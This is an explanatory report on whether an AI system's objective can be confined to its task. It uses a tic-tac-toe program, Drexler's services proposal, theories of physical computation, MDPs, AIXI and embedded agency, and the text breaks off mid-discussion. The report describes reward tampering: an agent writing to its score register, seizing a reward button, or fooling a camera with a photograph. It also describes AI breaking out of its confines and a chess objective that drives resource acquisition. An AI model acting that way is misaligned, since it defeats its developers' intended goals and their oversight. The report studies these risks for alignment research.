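# Game states and their physical records: can an AI system's objective be confined to its task?

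## What a game program stores, and the question it raises

A computer that plays a board game stores the position in memory as a pattern of electrical charge, along with whose turn it is and, at the end, a number for the result. The position is distinct from the pattern of charge, because the same position could be set up on a wooden board or printed in a newspaper diagram, and the rules of the game don't specify a physical medium. This difference has no consequences in ordinary play, but it raises a question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Does a system trained to win the game aim to win, or to bring about the memory state that normally goes with winning? If it aims for the memory state, a capable enough system could have reason to reach that state by some route other than good play.

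A *task variable* is a quantity mentioned in the statement of the task, such as the position, whose turn it is or who has won. A *record* is the physical state that stores a task variable in a particular machine, such as that of some memory cells, a register (a small store for a single number) or a display.

### One move through a tic-tac-toe program

Tic-tac-toe is simple enough to trace down to individual memory cells. In one possible program, nine cells hold the board, one per square, in rows from the top left. A cell contains 0 if its square is empty, 1 for an X and 2 for an O. A tenth cell records whose turn it is. A referee routine reads the nine cells, works out whether anyone has won, and writes the result to a score register. A display shows the board. The learner, a routine that plays X, has a table with an estimate of X's chance of winning from each position X's moves can leave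 on the board. Every estimate starts at 0.5.

The learner is a variant of an example from the standard textbook on the subject. *Tic-Tac-Toe*, an online tutorial on that example, contrasts it with minimax, a search method that assumes perfect play on both sides. Minimax plays the same way against every opponent, so it cannot exploit a weak opponent's mistakes as a learner can, whose table changes with experience.

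Suppose X holds the top-left corner and the centre, O holds the rest of the top row, and X is to move. The cells contain 1 2 2, 0 1 0, 0 0 0. The learner looks up the entry for the position that each of the five free squares would produce, and outputs the square with the highest entry. Occasionally it outputs a random square instead, so that it also tries moves it has neglected. If it picks the bottom right, a move routine confirms that the ninth cell contains 0 and writes a 1 there, which leaves 1 2 2, 0 1 0, 0 0 1. The referee checks the eight possible lines, finds a 1 in the first, fifth and ninth cells, and returns a win for X. It writes 1 to the score register; for a loss or a draw it would have written 0. The display routine shows the cells as crosses and noughts on a screen.

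Last comes the training update. It takes the table entry for the final position, V, and the number in the register, r, and moves the entry a tenth of the way toward that number:

V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

After a win, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.55, and a second win in the same position raises it to 0.595. The update then moves the entry for each of X's earlier positions a tenth of the way toward the entry for the position that followed, so over many games the effect of wins reaches the entries for the opening moves.

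Every step in this chain acts on physical states. The referee reads the game only from the cells, and the training update gets the result only from the register. If a fault put a 1 in the register after X had lost, the update would raise the entry for the lost position exactly as if X had won.

### What training rewards and what the trained system pursues

The tic-tac-toe learner is a simple case of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system acts, a number called the reward follows, and the training process adjusts the system so that acts leading to high reward become more frequent. The *training objective* is the quantity the process uses to make this adjustment, here the average score per game. A system trained this way does not necessarily pursue the score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019)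 made this distinction between the training objective and what the system pursues standard in alignment research.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the purpose a system was selected for from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. Some trained networks may do this, and many don't. When one does, the paper calls the criterion used in training the base objective and the criterion inside the network the mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below". This report calls them the training objective and the *learned objective*. Programmers write the training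 objective, while the learned objective is whatever the training process happened to find that performed well.

Their toy example is a maze. During training every door is red, and the system gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. A reward of 1 for reaching something red would give the same scores in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the trained system might go to the doors or to the red objects, and its high training scores can't tell us which.

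Hubinger and colleagues add that once training has finished, the outputs no longer depend on the training objective. In the tic-tac-toe program, disconnecting the score register after the last training game would not change the moves the learner chooses. They acknowledge that their account assumes internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective.

Read literally, the definition perhaps gives the tic-tac-toe learner a very small learned objective, since the learner searches a handful of moves for the highest entry in an explicit table. But a programmer wrote the search, and the table is a list of numbers indexed by patterns of cell contents. An inspector couldn't tell from the list whether the numbers concern the game or the cells. The question would matter more if the learner were replaced by a far more capable player that had an objective of its own, knew how the computer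 works and had some means of changing its memory.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller, and stands outside the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to affect. People usually describe game-playing programs as if they were Alexei, but a capable program is in Emmy's position because the board, the referee, the score and the program itself are all in the same machine.

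### The game, the record and the reward signal

The capable player's objective could be about the game itself: X gets three in a row by legal moves. An objective like this, whose value depends only on task variables, is a *task-scoped objective*. The objective could also be about the board record, where the goal is three 1s in a line of cells, or about the reward signal, which is the number in the score register. The register is also a record, since it stores who won, but it deserves separate treatment because the training update gets the result only from there. Objectives about the cells or the register are *record-directed*, meaning that their value depends on what the record contains, regardless of how it came to contain it.

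As long as the program works as designed, the three candidates give the same result for every finished game. They differ only when something makes the records stop matching the game, and then each rates as good an act that the others rate as neutral or bad.

Take the game first. In the middle of play a hardware fault changes a 0 to a 1 and completes a line of crosses that nobody played. The referee declares a win. A player that cares about the game has reason to change the cell back and play on, because X has not won yet. If the player's objective concerned the cells or the register, the repair would offer it nothing and might cost it a win. (The example takes for granted that the game still has a position of its own when the cells are wrong, presumably the one that the moves so far produce under the rules. That needs an argument.)

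Suppose X has lost, the referee has finished, and the training update has already used the score of 0. Overwriting the cells of the board record to show three crosses in a row would then satisfy only an objective about those cells, because it would change neither the result of the game nor the score.

The reward signal favours a more direct method, which is to leave the board alone and write a 1 to the register after a loss, before the training update reads it. *Reinforcement Learning*, the Sutton and Barto textbook behind the tic-tac-toe example, treats the computation of reward as part of the environment, on the grounds that the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. That is true of the simple learner, which can only output a square, but it may not be true of the capable player.

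### Why the question came up: AI as a set of services

This question matters in practice because some proposals aim to make advanced AI safe by keeping each system's objective inside a narrow task. The most developed is in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler expected advanced AI to take the form of a growing collection of services, and he argued against picturing it as a single agent with long-range goals. Each service would deliver a bounded result with bounded resources and time, and together the services could do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services.

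Drexler's main example is translation. A system that turns one string of text into another might draw on history, chemistry and psychology, at a level beyond any human translator, and still have no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Plans to gain resources or avoid shutdown would be wasted effort for such a system. If training also penalizes computation, he argued, stronger optimization will tend to remove abilities the task doesn't need, much as the design of a racing car leaves no room for passengers.

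He also argued that there is no special reason to think a trained system pursues its reward signal. When the AI company DeepMind trained agents to play many Atari games, the scores from different games were not comparable, so researchers had to keep rescaling them to get useful learning signals. Numbers that developers adjust for convenience look more like guidance for training than something the agent values. This is a good reason not to assume that a system's objective is reward, but it doesn't rule that out. Drexler also warned that reinforcement learning could drive harmful behaviour on a large scale, for instance in a system with internet access and the objective of moving money into designated accounts.

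The same report contains a harder case for the proposal. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking around 1990 that the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. This objective is purely about chess and would pass any test for being task-scoped, yet it still gives a reason to act on the physical world as a means. Drexler answers that such subgoals are useful only for goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that practical tasks have limits on both. That seems right, but it means his proposal depends heavily on the limits on time and resources, because restricting what an objective is about does not by itself limit what a system does to achieve it.

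Descriptions also differ somewhat on what a service's objective is about. Translation can be described abstractly as a function from strings to strings. Commenting on Rohin Shah's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a LessWrong summary of the report of the same name, Peter McCluskey wrote that a deployed neural network cares only about a specific set of numbers that it outputs. He explained that its objective is bounded in terms of the parts of spacetime it cares about, and numbers at a place and time are a record. McCluskey meant this as a clarification of Drexler. The two descriptions hardly differ in practice for translation, but they give the capable tic-tac-toe player different objectives. He added that one normally infers such an objective from an understanding of the system, so his description may claim less about the network's internal workings than it seems to.

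The Go question comes from the same discussion. According to Shah's summary, a system under strong pressure toward a narrow task would rarely find a plan for breaking out of its confines, and training would remove the habit of looking for one. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the box is full of holes, that breaking out is easy, and that nobody knows how to tell what counts as a hole. Another, ESRogs, answered with the test case of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. According to *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018), the program learns to predict which moves are better than others and uses those predictions to think a few moves ahead. ESRogs asked whether AlphaZero would ever turn to the physical world to get more computing power if its developers simply kept training it at Go.

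ESRogs thought not, and said the program could become superhuman many times over without doing so. He accepted that with enough computation it might stumble on a sequence of moves that crashes the software. But he expected crashes long before anything like an escape, and suspected that either would take too much computation to matter. He was interested in how much less bounded a task could become before the system lost its focus on it, and how general a system one could build from such focused parts.

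Shah gave the objector a different reply, arguing that a system gets good at breaking out only by practising, and that training would discourage the behaviour because the first clumsy attempt would not help with the task. Another participant, Donald Hobson, countered that an algorithm that got stuck so easily would not be very intelligent or useful, and that people often notice that a good plan must exist and carry it out at the first attempt. They can both be right, because their points concern different systems. Shah's argument applies to a learner that acquires each skill by trial and error inside the task. It is much less reassuring about a planner that already has knowledge of computers from elsewhere, and Shah himself complains in his summary that Drexler had not engaged with systems that learn or plan after deployment.

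It is also hard to tell from AlphaZero's behavior whether its objective concerns the game of Go or the stored result. Extra computing power would help with either objective, so an attempt to get it would not show which one the program had. The program can only output Go moves, so it would stay within the game under either objective.

The Go question therefore leaves two others open. The first is whether a task-scoped objective is well defined, given that every position a machine processes is some arrangement of the machine's own parts. The second is whether training would produce one. If no fact separates "X has won" from "the cells show that X has won", there is no distinct task-scoped objective for training to produce. If the difference is real, training may still fail to select between the two, as it failed to select between doors and red things in the maze.

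## When a physical state counts as a game position

A task-scoped objective can be well defined only if there is a fact about which position a machine is storing. The nine cells of the tic-tac-toe program contain voltages, which look nothing like crosses, so someone has to supply a rule for reading the cells as a board. A sceptic can ask whether that rule describes anything real about the machine, or whether someone could use a similar rule to read any object as a board.

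### Games as formal systems

In *Semantic engines* (1981), the philosopher John Haugeland explains what a position is by describing a formal system as a game in which players move tokens according to rules. Stating the tokens, the starting position and the moves each position allows is enough to define such a system. His example is peg solitaire, where a peg jumps over its neighbour into an empty hole and the player removes the jumped peg. The game is self-contained, because the colour and weight of the pegs, the weather and a fire in the building make no difference to it. It is also perfectly definite, since a peg is either in a hole or not, and a player can tell whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. Haugeland calls a game with these properties digital.

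It follows that the pegs could just as well be marbles, or helicopters on a big enough board. Haugeland describes a game that looks nothing like peg solitaire, in which the player switches dominoes between two baskets, three at a time. Each of the thirty-three dominoes is marked with a letter and a number. This label gives the address of a hole in peg solitaire, and the domino's basket shows whether that hole is full, so every position and every legal move in one game has a counterpart in the other. Haugeland calls such games formally equivalent. Tic-tac-toe is formally equivalent to a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9 and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. When the numbers are arranged in a magic square, the winning sets of three are its eight rows, columns and diagonals.

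So patterns of charge can serve as the tokens of a game just as well as pencil marks can. The Open University course text *Formal systems* makes the same point about a chess knight, which might be a carved horse, a piece of broccoli or a pattern of voltages.

Haugeland writes that a game is perfectly definite, "barring outright mistakes or breakdowns". That qualification matters here because a memory chip storing the position can change in ways the rules don't allow. In the formal game, a square never changes by itself, because the rules list every way one position can follow another.

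### The realization map

A *realization map* assigns to each physical state of a machine the task state it stores, or none. For the tic-tac-toe program, it first turns voltages into bits, conventionally 1 for high and 0 for low, and then reads the bits in pairs, one pair per square. The pair 00 means an empty square, 01 means an X, 10 means an O, and 11 has no meaning.

Nine cells of two bits can hold 4⁹ = 262,144 patterns. Only 3⁹ = 19,683 of them, about 7.5%, avoid the meaningless pair and decode to a board. X moves first and the players alternate, so a board in legal play must have as many Xs as Os or one more, which leaves 6,046. Play also stops at a win, which rules out another 568 boards that could arise only if the players continued after one. That leaves 5,478 boards that legal play can reach, including the empty one.

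| Marks on the board | Right numbers of X and O | Play went on after a win | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| 3 | 252 | 0 | 252 |
| 4 | 756 | 0 | 756 |
| 5 | 1,260 | 0 | 1,260 |
| 6 | 1,680 | 160 | 1,520 |
| 7 | 1,260 | 120 | 1,140 |
| 8 | 630 | 240 | 390 |
| 9 | 126 | 48 | 78 |
| Total | 6,046 | 568 | 5,478 |

For instance, there are 1,680 ways to place three Xs and three Os. X has a complete line in 160 of them, so the game had already ended at the fifth mark.

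So far the map is only a dictionary. It also has to fit what the machine does. Take the position from the traced game, where X is about to play the bottom right. One way to find the next board is to let the machine run until the move routine has written a 1 in the ninth cell, and then decode the cells. Another is to decode the cells first and make the move on paper. The two routes ought to end at the same board. When they do so for every position the machine can store and every legal move, the map *commutes* with the dynamics:

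R(step(p, m)) = move(R(p), m)

Here p is the physical state, R is the realization map and m is any legal move in the position R(p). The function "step" gives the physical state that results when the program receives m, and "move" gives the board that the rules prescribe. The decoded board should not change between moves.

*When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) uses the same condition to separate physical systems that compute from those that don't. It requires only approximate agreement, as when physicists compare a prediction with a measurement. But in a digital machine, voltage thresholds absorb small disturbances, so the game program can meet the condition exactly. Making the condition hold is ordinary engineering work, which *When does a control system compute?* (2026) describes as debugging. This includes debugging how people set up the system and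 read its output.

Horsman and colleagues add that the link between a physical thing and its abstract description depends on a tested theory of the device and isn't itself mathematical. Strictly, the function R takes a description of the voltages as its input, so if the theory behind that description is wrong, the reading will be wrong too. They give the example of the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. An unexpected cable connection had put incorrect time stamps on the detections, but it hadn't changed when the neutrinos arrived.

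They also point out that changing only the decoding can change which computation a system performs. In the game program, if we read 01 as O and 10 as X, and reverse how we read the turn cell and the result to match, the new map commutes just as the old one did. The adding-up-to-15 game gives another map that commutes. These alternatives do little harm, because formally equivalent readings give the same winner once the names are translated. (Causal abstraction, a more recent theory of when a high-level model faithfully describes a low-level mechanism, builds on a similar condition.) The worry is that a much wilder map might also commute.

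### Could a rock play tic-tac-toe?

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, meaning any formal system with a finite list of states and fixed rules for passing between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument before attacking it. It needs roughly these premises:

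1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity reach it from outside.
2. Any collection of an object's exact states, however unlike one another, counts as one physical state of the object.
3. An object implements a formal system over a period if some map from its physical states to the formal states makes them follow one another as the rules say.

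Putnam divides a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. By the first premise, no exact state occurs in two stages. He groups the odd-numbered stages as A and the even-numbered stages as B, so the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA. The same method produces a game of tic-tac-toe. If we label the rock's first minute "empty board", its second "X in the corner", and so on through the traced game, the rock contains a win for X in its sixth minute.

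John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a simpler argument. He said that the wall behind him was, on a suitable interpretation, running the WordStar word processor, so whether something computes depends on the observer. If that were right, "the cells show a win for X" would not describe anything particular to the cells, since the same would be true of a wall. An objective about the stored position would then have no definite content.

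Chalmers considers rejecting the second premise on the ground that such collections are unnatural, but he doubts that anyone can objectively separate natural collections from unnatural ones. He attacks the third premise instead. He argues that a system implements an automaton only if each state would lead to the right next state however the system came to be in it. This must hold for every transition in the rules, including those that never came up. The rock fails this test. If X had played the bottom left instead, the program would have stored a different board, but the rock would have been in the same state in its sixth minute.

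This answers the rock example, but Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument to meet his own objection. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings satisfies even the stronger conditions for any automaton that takes no input. For automata that take inputs, the object also needs a memory that enters a distinct state for each sequence of inputs. With that memory, it implements every automaton whose outputs it reproduces. Chalmers finds this result troubling for a theory of mind, where the internal workings matter.

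It seems less troubling for games. Two people who play by post and keep only a list of moves still have a position, which either can work out by replaying the list. A list of moves is an acceptable way to store a board, even if it would be odd to say the list contains nine squares.

To exclude cases like the input memory, Chalmers requires the physical state to have parts. Each component of the formal state must correspond to its own region of the system, and the components must affect one another as the rules describe. The nine cells fit this requirement well. Fake implementations remain possible in principle, but every part would have to keep track of the whole previous state, so the system would grow at every step. Chalmers calculates that one with only three parts would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps. By the same reasoning, a nine-part fake would grow ninefold with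 each move, or about 387 million times over a full game of tic-tac-toe. If it started at eighteen bits, it would end at a little under a gigabyte. His argument from size is therefore reassuring about minds but weaker for very small games. Even so, such a device would have to respond correctly to each move, which a rock does not do.

Chalmers also worries that the requirement of separate regions may be too strict. With virtual memory, an operating system can store an item in different physical places at different times and locate it through a pointer. The record of the top-left square might therefore be in one part of a chip now and in another part a second later. A realization map for a real computer has to follow the pointers, and the record of a square is whichever cells the machine would read to get the square's contents.

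Bishop (2002) renews the sceptical argument in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite time every open system goes through the states of one run of a program on one input. He uses this claim to argue that functional organization can never explain conscious experience. Whether or not that argument succeeds, a game is an easier case. Its rules specify what would follow from each legal move, whether or not anyone makes it, so it is fair to require that anything storing the game would also change to match whichever legal move was made.

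Gualtiero Piccinini replies to the triviality argument by adding a requirement about function. On his mechanistic account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) sets out, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the job of processing states according to a rule. A rock's parts have no such job. The rule must depend only on certain differences between states, not on what they are made of, which is also Haugeland's point about marbles and helicopters. The account also allows for errors. If a machine built to compute one function produces the wrong output, then on the mechanistic account it has malfunctioned, whereas on a purely causal account there is always some other function that it computed correctly.

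Piccinini's own view has since moved on. The Brains Blog reports that his 2024 book with Neal Anderson replaces the mechanistic framework with a "robust mapping account", and a contributor to the same blog objects that scientists should simply choose whichever computational descriptions serve their purposes best. That dispute is hard to settle in general, but it makes little difference to a program that somebody wrote to play a game. The causal structure of the machine rules out nearly all maps, and its design settles what most of its parts are for. Whether the cells decode to a given board is then a factual question. (Whether anything inside a trained network is *about* that board is a further question, and belongs to theories of representation.)

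### One flipped bit

In the earlier position with X to move, the cells contain 1 2 2, 0 1 0, 0 0 0. O has just played. Before the referee checks the board, a hardware fault flips one bit of the ninth cell, changing it from 00 to 01, so the empty bottom-right square now reads as an X. The referee finds Xs in the first, fifth and ninth cells and reports a win.

The board has eighteen bits, so eighteen single faults were possible. Four would turn an occupied square into the meaningless pair 11. Seven would produce a board that legal play can't reach, usually because O has too many marks. The other seven would produce boards that look legal, and the false win is one of these. Its nine cells match, bit for bit, the cells at the end of the traced game, where X won by playing in the bottom right. Only the tenth cell, which still marks X as the player to move, shows that the win is false. If a second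 fault had changed that cell too, the whole board record would have been the same as after a real win.

The change in the decoded board violates the commuting condition, because nobody moved and the board should have stayed the same. But the condition applies to steps, so we can't check it from the final pattern alone.

Such faults also happen in practice. In the Belgian election of 18 May 2003, the electronic count in the municipality of Schaerbeek credited one candidate with more preference votes than the candidate's whole list had received. jmason.ie's *Report on Belgium's Magic 4096 Votes* (2003), quoting a digital-rights newsletter, puts the error at exactly 4,096 votes. Investigators tested the computer, could not reproduce the error, and concluded that a bit in its memory had probably flipped spontaneously. The main evidence is the size of the error, since a stored count increases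 by 4,096, or 2¹², when its thirteenth binary digit changes from 0 to 1. According to Next Nature (2017), the academic Bharat Bhuva later named solar radiation as the most likely cause, but this is inferred from the size of the error, and nobody observed the flip.

People noticed the error because the total was impossible, much as some faulty boards are unreachable. A flip in the fifth digit would have added sixteen votes and might well have gone unnoticed. In either case the stored figure would have been wrong, because the candidate's real total is the number of votes people cast for them.

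### Did X win?

The Schaerbeek count seems an easy case because everyone accepts that votes come from voters. In the tic-tac-toe program, whether X has won depends on the criterion. Under a *state criterion*, X has won if the record, decoded by the realization map, shows three crosses in a line. Under a *history criterion*, X has won if legal moves from the starting position led to that line. The flipped bit therefore produced a won game under the state criterion, but under the history criterion X and O have two marks each and it is X's turn.

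In normal play, nobody has to choose between the board decoded from the cells and the board given by the rules, because the two agree. Both are empty at the start, and they still agree after each move as long as the map commutes at every step. If it fails to commute at one step, the two boards differ, and "the game state" can then mean either one.

The philosophy of games gives some support to the history criterion. In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle distinguished rules that regulate something people could do without them, such as eating, from constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. Constitutive rules often have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Without the rules of chess, people could still push pieces of wood around, but they could not checkmate anyone. A memory fault follows no rule of tic-tac-toe, so it is hard to see how it could count as a move.

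Searle's formula doesn't settle the matter by itself, because the answer depends on what replaces X. In his own examples, he defines checkmate as an attack on the king that no move can answer, which is a fact about the arrangement of the pieces, but a touchdown requires a player to cross the goal line with the ball *while a play is in progress*. A rule for tic-tac-toe could take either form. It could use a state criterion, such as "three crosses in a line count as a win", or a history criterion, such as "three crosses in a line, placed in turn, count as a win".

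Bernard Suits made a stronger claim in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He held that a game has a goal that can be described without mentioning its rules, such as crossing a finishing line first, and rules that forbid more efficient ways of reaching it. A runner who gets to the line first by cutting across the middle of the track has not won the race. For Suits, a cheat cannot win at all, because winning a game requires playing it, and playing it requires following its rules. In the program, three 1s in a line of cells are like crossing the finishing line, and they count as a win only if legal moves put them there. The same argument applies to the flipped bit, even though no player cheated.

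Suits's view is stricter than ordinary speech, in which people do say that a team won by cheating. The state criterion also has good uses. A newspaper chess problem shows a position that may never have come up in any game, yet readers easily treat it as a position. Developers may also want to start a program from positions they set up by hand. A strict history criterion would make all of these positions meaningless, so a sensible version needs a rule for where histories may begin, such as at the usual starting position or at any board the players agree on.

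Storing more information doesn't by itself provide a history criterion either. Chess needs some history even in normal play, since a player may not castle after the king has moved, and the arrangement of the pieces doesn't always show whether it has. Chess programs keep that information in extra bits, which a fault can also flip. A complete log of moves would expose the false win in the bottom right, because it would contain no move that produced it. But an objective based on the log is still about a record, and someone able to change the board could perhaps also change the log.

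The choice of criterion determines whether an objective about the game can be about anything besides the board record. Suppose a player's objective is that X wins. If "wins" has its state meaning, the objective depends on what the nine cells decode to, however they came to do so, which makes it record-directed by definition. It would still differ from an objective about the score register, but satisfying it would always satisfy an objective about the cells, and vice versa. If "wins" has its history meaning, one can be satisfied without the other. The player that repairs a faulty cell and continues the game has a reason to do so only if it wants a win reached by legal moves.

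The history criterion still depends on physics, because moves are physical events too. Suppose the learner selects the bottom left, a fault on the way to the move routine changes the output to the bottom right, and the routine places a cross there in the normal way. One could say that X played the bottom right, as a chess player who lets go of a piece on the wrong square has usually still moved it there. One could also say that X never made that move. The rules of tic-tac-toe don't cover the case, so whoever defines the objective has to decide which physical events count as moves, just as they had to decide which voltages count as crosses.

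## Models that place the agent and its reward outside the world

The standard mathematical models of reinforcement learning specify in advance which events count as moves and what counts as a result. They treat the agent and its environment as separate, interacting only through fixed channels for actions, observations and reward. Such a model is called a *Cartesian formalism*, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. In some of these models an objective about the game alone is easy to define, but it is harder to say how much we can infer from this about a program whose board, score and decision procedure all share one machine.

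### Tic-tac-toe as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a function p:

p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, if the agent takes action a in state s

The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent's objective is to have a policy with the highest possible expected total reward, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

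V(s) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, starting from s and following the policy

Tic-tac-toe can be put in this form from X's side. The states are the boards on which X is to move or the game is over, and the actions are the free squares. The opponent is part of the environment, so p includes O's reply. The reward is 1 when the new board is a win for X and 0 otherwise. In the traced position, X holds the top-left corner and the centre, and O holds the rest of the top row. Playing the bottom right wins at once and is worth 1. Playing the bottom left leaves X with two threats, of which O can block only one, so X wins a turn later, which is worth 0.9 when γ = 0.9.

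Nothing in this model corresponds to the score register. p returns the reward as a number along with the next board, and every action is a choice of square, so no action can write to a register, change a memory cell or edit p. V depends only on boards, moves and the rules, so the objective of maximizing V is task-scoped by construction. The model doesn't need a realization map, because it has no physical states to decode. If play starts from the empty board, the choice between a state criterion and a history criterion also makes no difference, because p leads only to boards that legal moves can produce.

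All of this follows from the modeller's choice of states and actions. The definition of a Markov decision process also allows a process whose states are patterns of memory, including the register, and whose actions include writing a 1 there. An objective about the register would be just as well defined in that process, so describing a task as a Markov decision process doesn't by itself make its objective task-scoped. Some researchers also study decision processes in which the reward function itself can change.

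In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, though they grant that it presumably happens inside the learner's own body. They do this because the computation defines the task facing the agent and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This requirement is a condition for using the model properly, and a player that can write to its own score register doesn't meet it.

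Another example comes from Majeed's doctoral thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Australian National University, 2021). A chess player can move their feet without affecting the game, unless they accidentally knock the board over. Majeed suggests that a model can heavily penalize such an invalid action, map it back to a valid one, or treat it as doing nothing. Each option works mathematically, but in a real room somebody has to notice the fallen board and impose the penalty or put the pieces back, and the model assumes that this happens.

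### AIXI

In the tic-tac-toe process the modeller writes p down. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealized agent for an environment it doesn't know. At step k, planning ahead to step m, it chooses its action as follows:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w

w = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, U is a universal computer, q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The term w adds up contributions from every program that, when given the actions a₁ to aₘ, prints exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ, which excludes programs that contradict what has already happened. A program's contribution halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much.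 The sums then average over what the environment might return, and each "max" reflects the assumption that AIXI will choose its best action at that later step. AIXI outputs the first action of the best plan. Nobody can run AIXI, because no computer can calculate w.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, pictures the arrangement as a wall with two slits between agent and environment. Sensory information comes in through one slit, and actions go out through the other. Reward comes in with the observations. Majeed notes that an external function can also compute the reward from what the agent perceives, and that the two versions are formally equivalent under mild assumptions.

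AIXI's actions cannot move the slits or change the addition rₖ + … + rₘ, so its objective is well defined too. But AIXI maximizes the total of the numbers that arrive, which may not match the task. If the environment is a tic-tac-toe program that sends a 1 exactly when X wins, collecting reward and winning are the same thing. If the environment is instead a physical world in which a programmer presses a button to send reward, the button is on the environment's side of the wall, where actions can affect it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that controlling the button would earn more reward than working out what the programmer wants. Soares describes a similar case, in which the reward depends on smiling faces in a video stream and the agent puts a photograph in front of the camera.

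Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau found in 2011 that some AIXI-like agents take control of their own input. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) compares these agents to rats given direct control over the stimulation of their reward circuitry. So the protection that a Cartesian formalism gives depends on what the modeller includes in the environment. The board process includes only a game, while AIXI considers every computable environment, including ones in which the source of the reward is a physical object the agent can reach.

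### What changes for Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use Alexei, a video game player, to explain agents like AIXI, which they call dualistic. For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to images on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change him.

Emmy is an *embedded agent*, a physical part of the world she acts on. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. These differences cause problems in several areas, including logic, prediction and objectives.

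AIXI's objective is the total reward it receives through an input channel outside the world. Emmy has no such channel. A reward register in her world is a physical object, as is the wire leading to it, so someone has to specify which physical quantity, if any, her objective refers to, and whether it matters how that quantity came to have its value. These questions don't arise in the Cartesian model, because its reward is a variable with no physical location.

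An agent that uses an objective to choose must also compare what would follow from each option. Alexei can try different button presses in the function. Emmy's choice is an event in her own world, where only one option happens, and it is unclear what the others would have led to. Soares gives an example that AIXI's formalism can't express. A box contains ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could instead crack the box open and take all ten, but this requires a very large amount of computation, and a thermometer in the box destroys every prize if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward is 1 for taking a prize, 10 for cracking the box and 0 for overheating. The value of trying to crack the box therefore depends on the agent's hardware. AIXI's formalism can't represent this because it lets the reward depend on the agent's actions, but not on how much computation the agent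 used to choose them.

Because Emmy is smaller than her world, she has to use a simplified model of it, and her objective has to refer to something in that model. Soares considers an agent whose goal is to make diamond, which he defines as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even with a goal this exact, someone has to work out which parts of the agent's world model represent atoms. A correct model might be written in terms of quantum mechanics, where atoms would correspond only loosely to parts of the model, with many borderline cases. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem and leaves it open. The goal "X has won" is easier in one respect, because the designers of a game program can supply the realization map. But a player that had learned its own model of the machine from experience would still have to locate the board in that model.

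Emmy's objective is also stored somewhere. A fault could alter it, or she could alter it herself while trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant ask how she could be sure she wouldn't change her original goals in a bad way. AIXI doesn't face this problem because its objective is part of its definition.

### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

People who work on these questions had usually assumed, without a proof, that the most direct way of embedding AIXI fails. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to check. Ordinary AIXI treats its own past actions as given and predicts only what the environment sends back. Their variant, joint AIXI, applies the same preference for short programs to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had generated both. (A percept is an observation together with its reward.)

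This puts the actions inside the world, in the sense that the same laws have to explain them. As a side effect, the agent's own actions become evidence about the environment, so a hypothesis that predicted the actions well gains weight even if it predicts little about the percepts.

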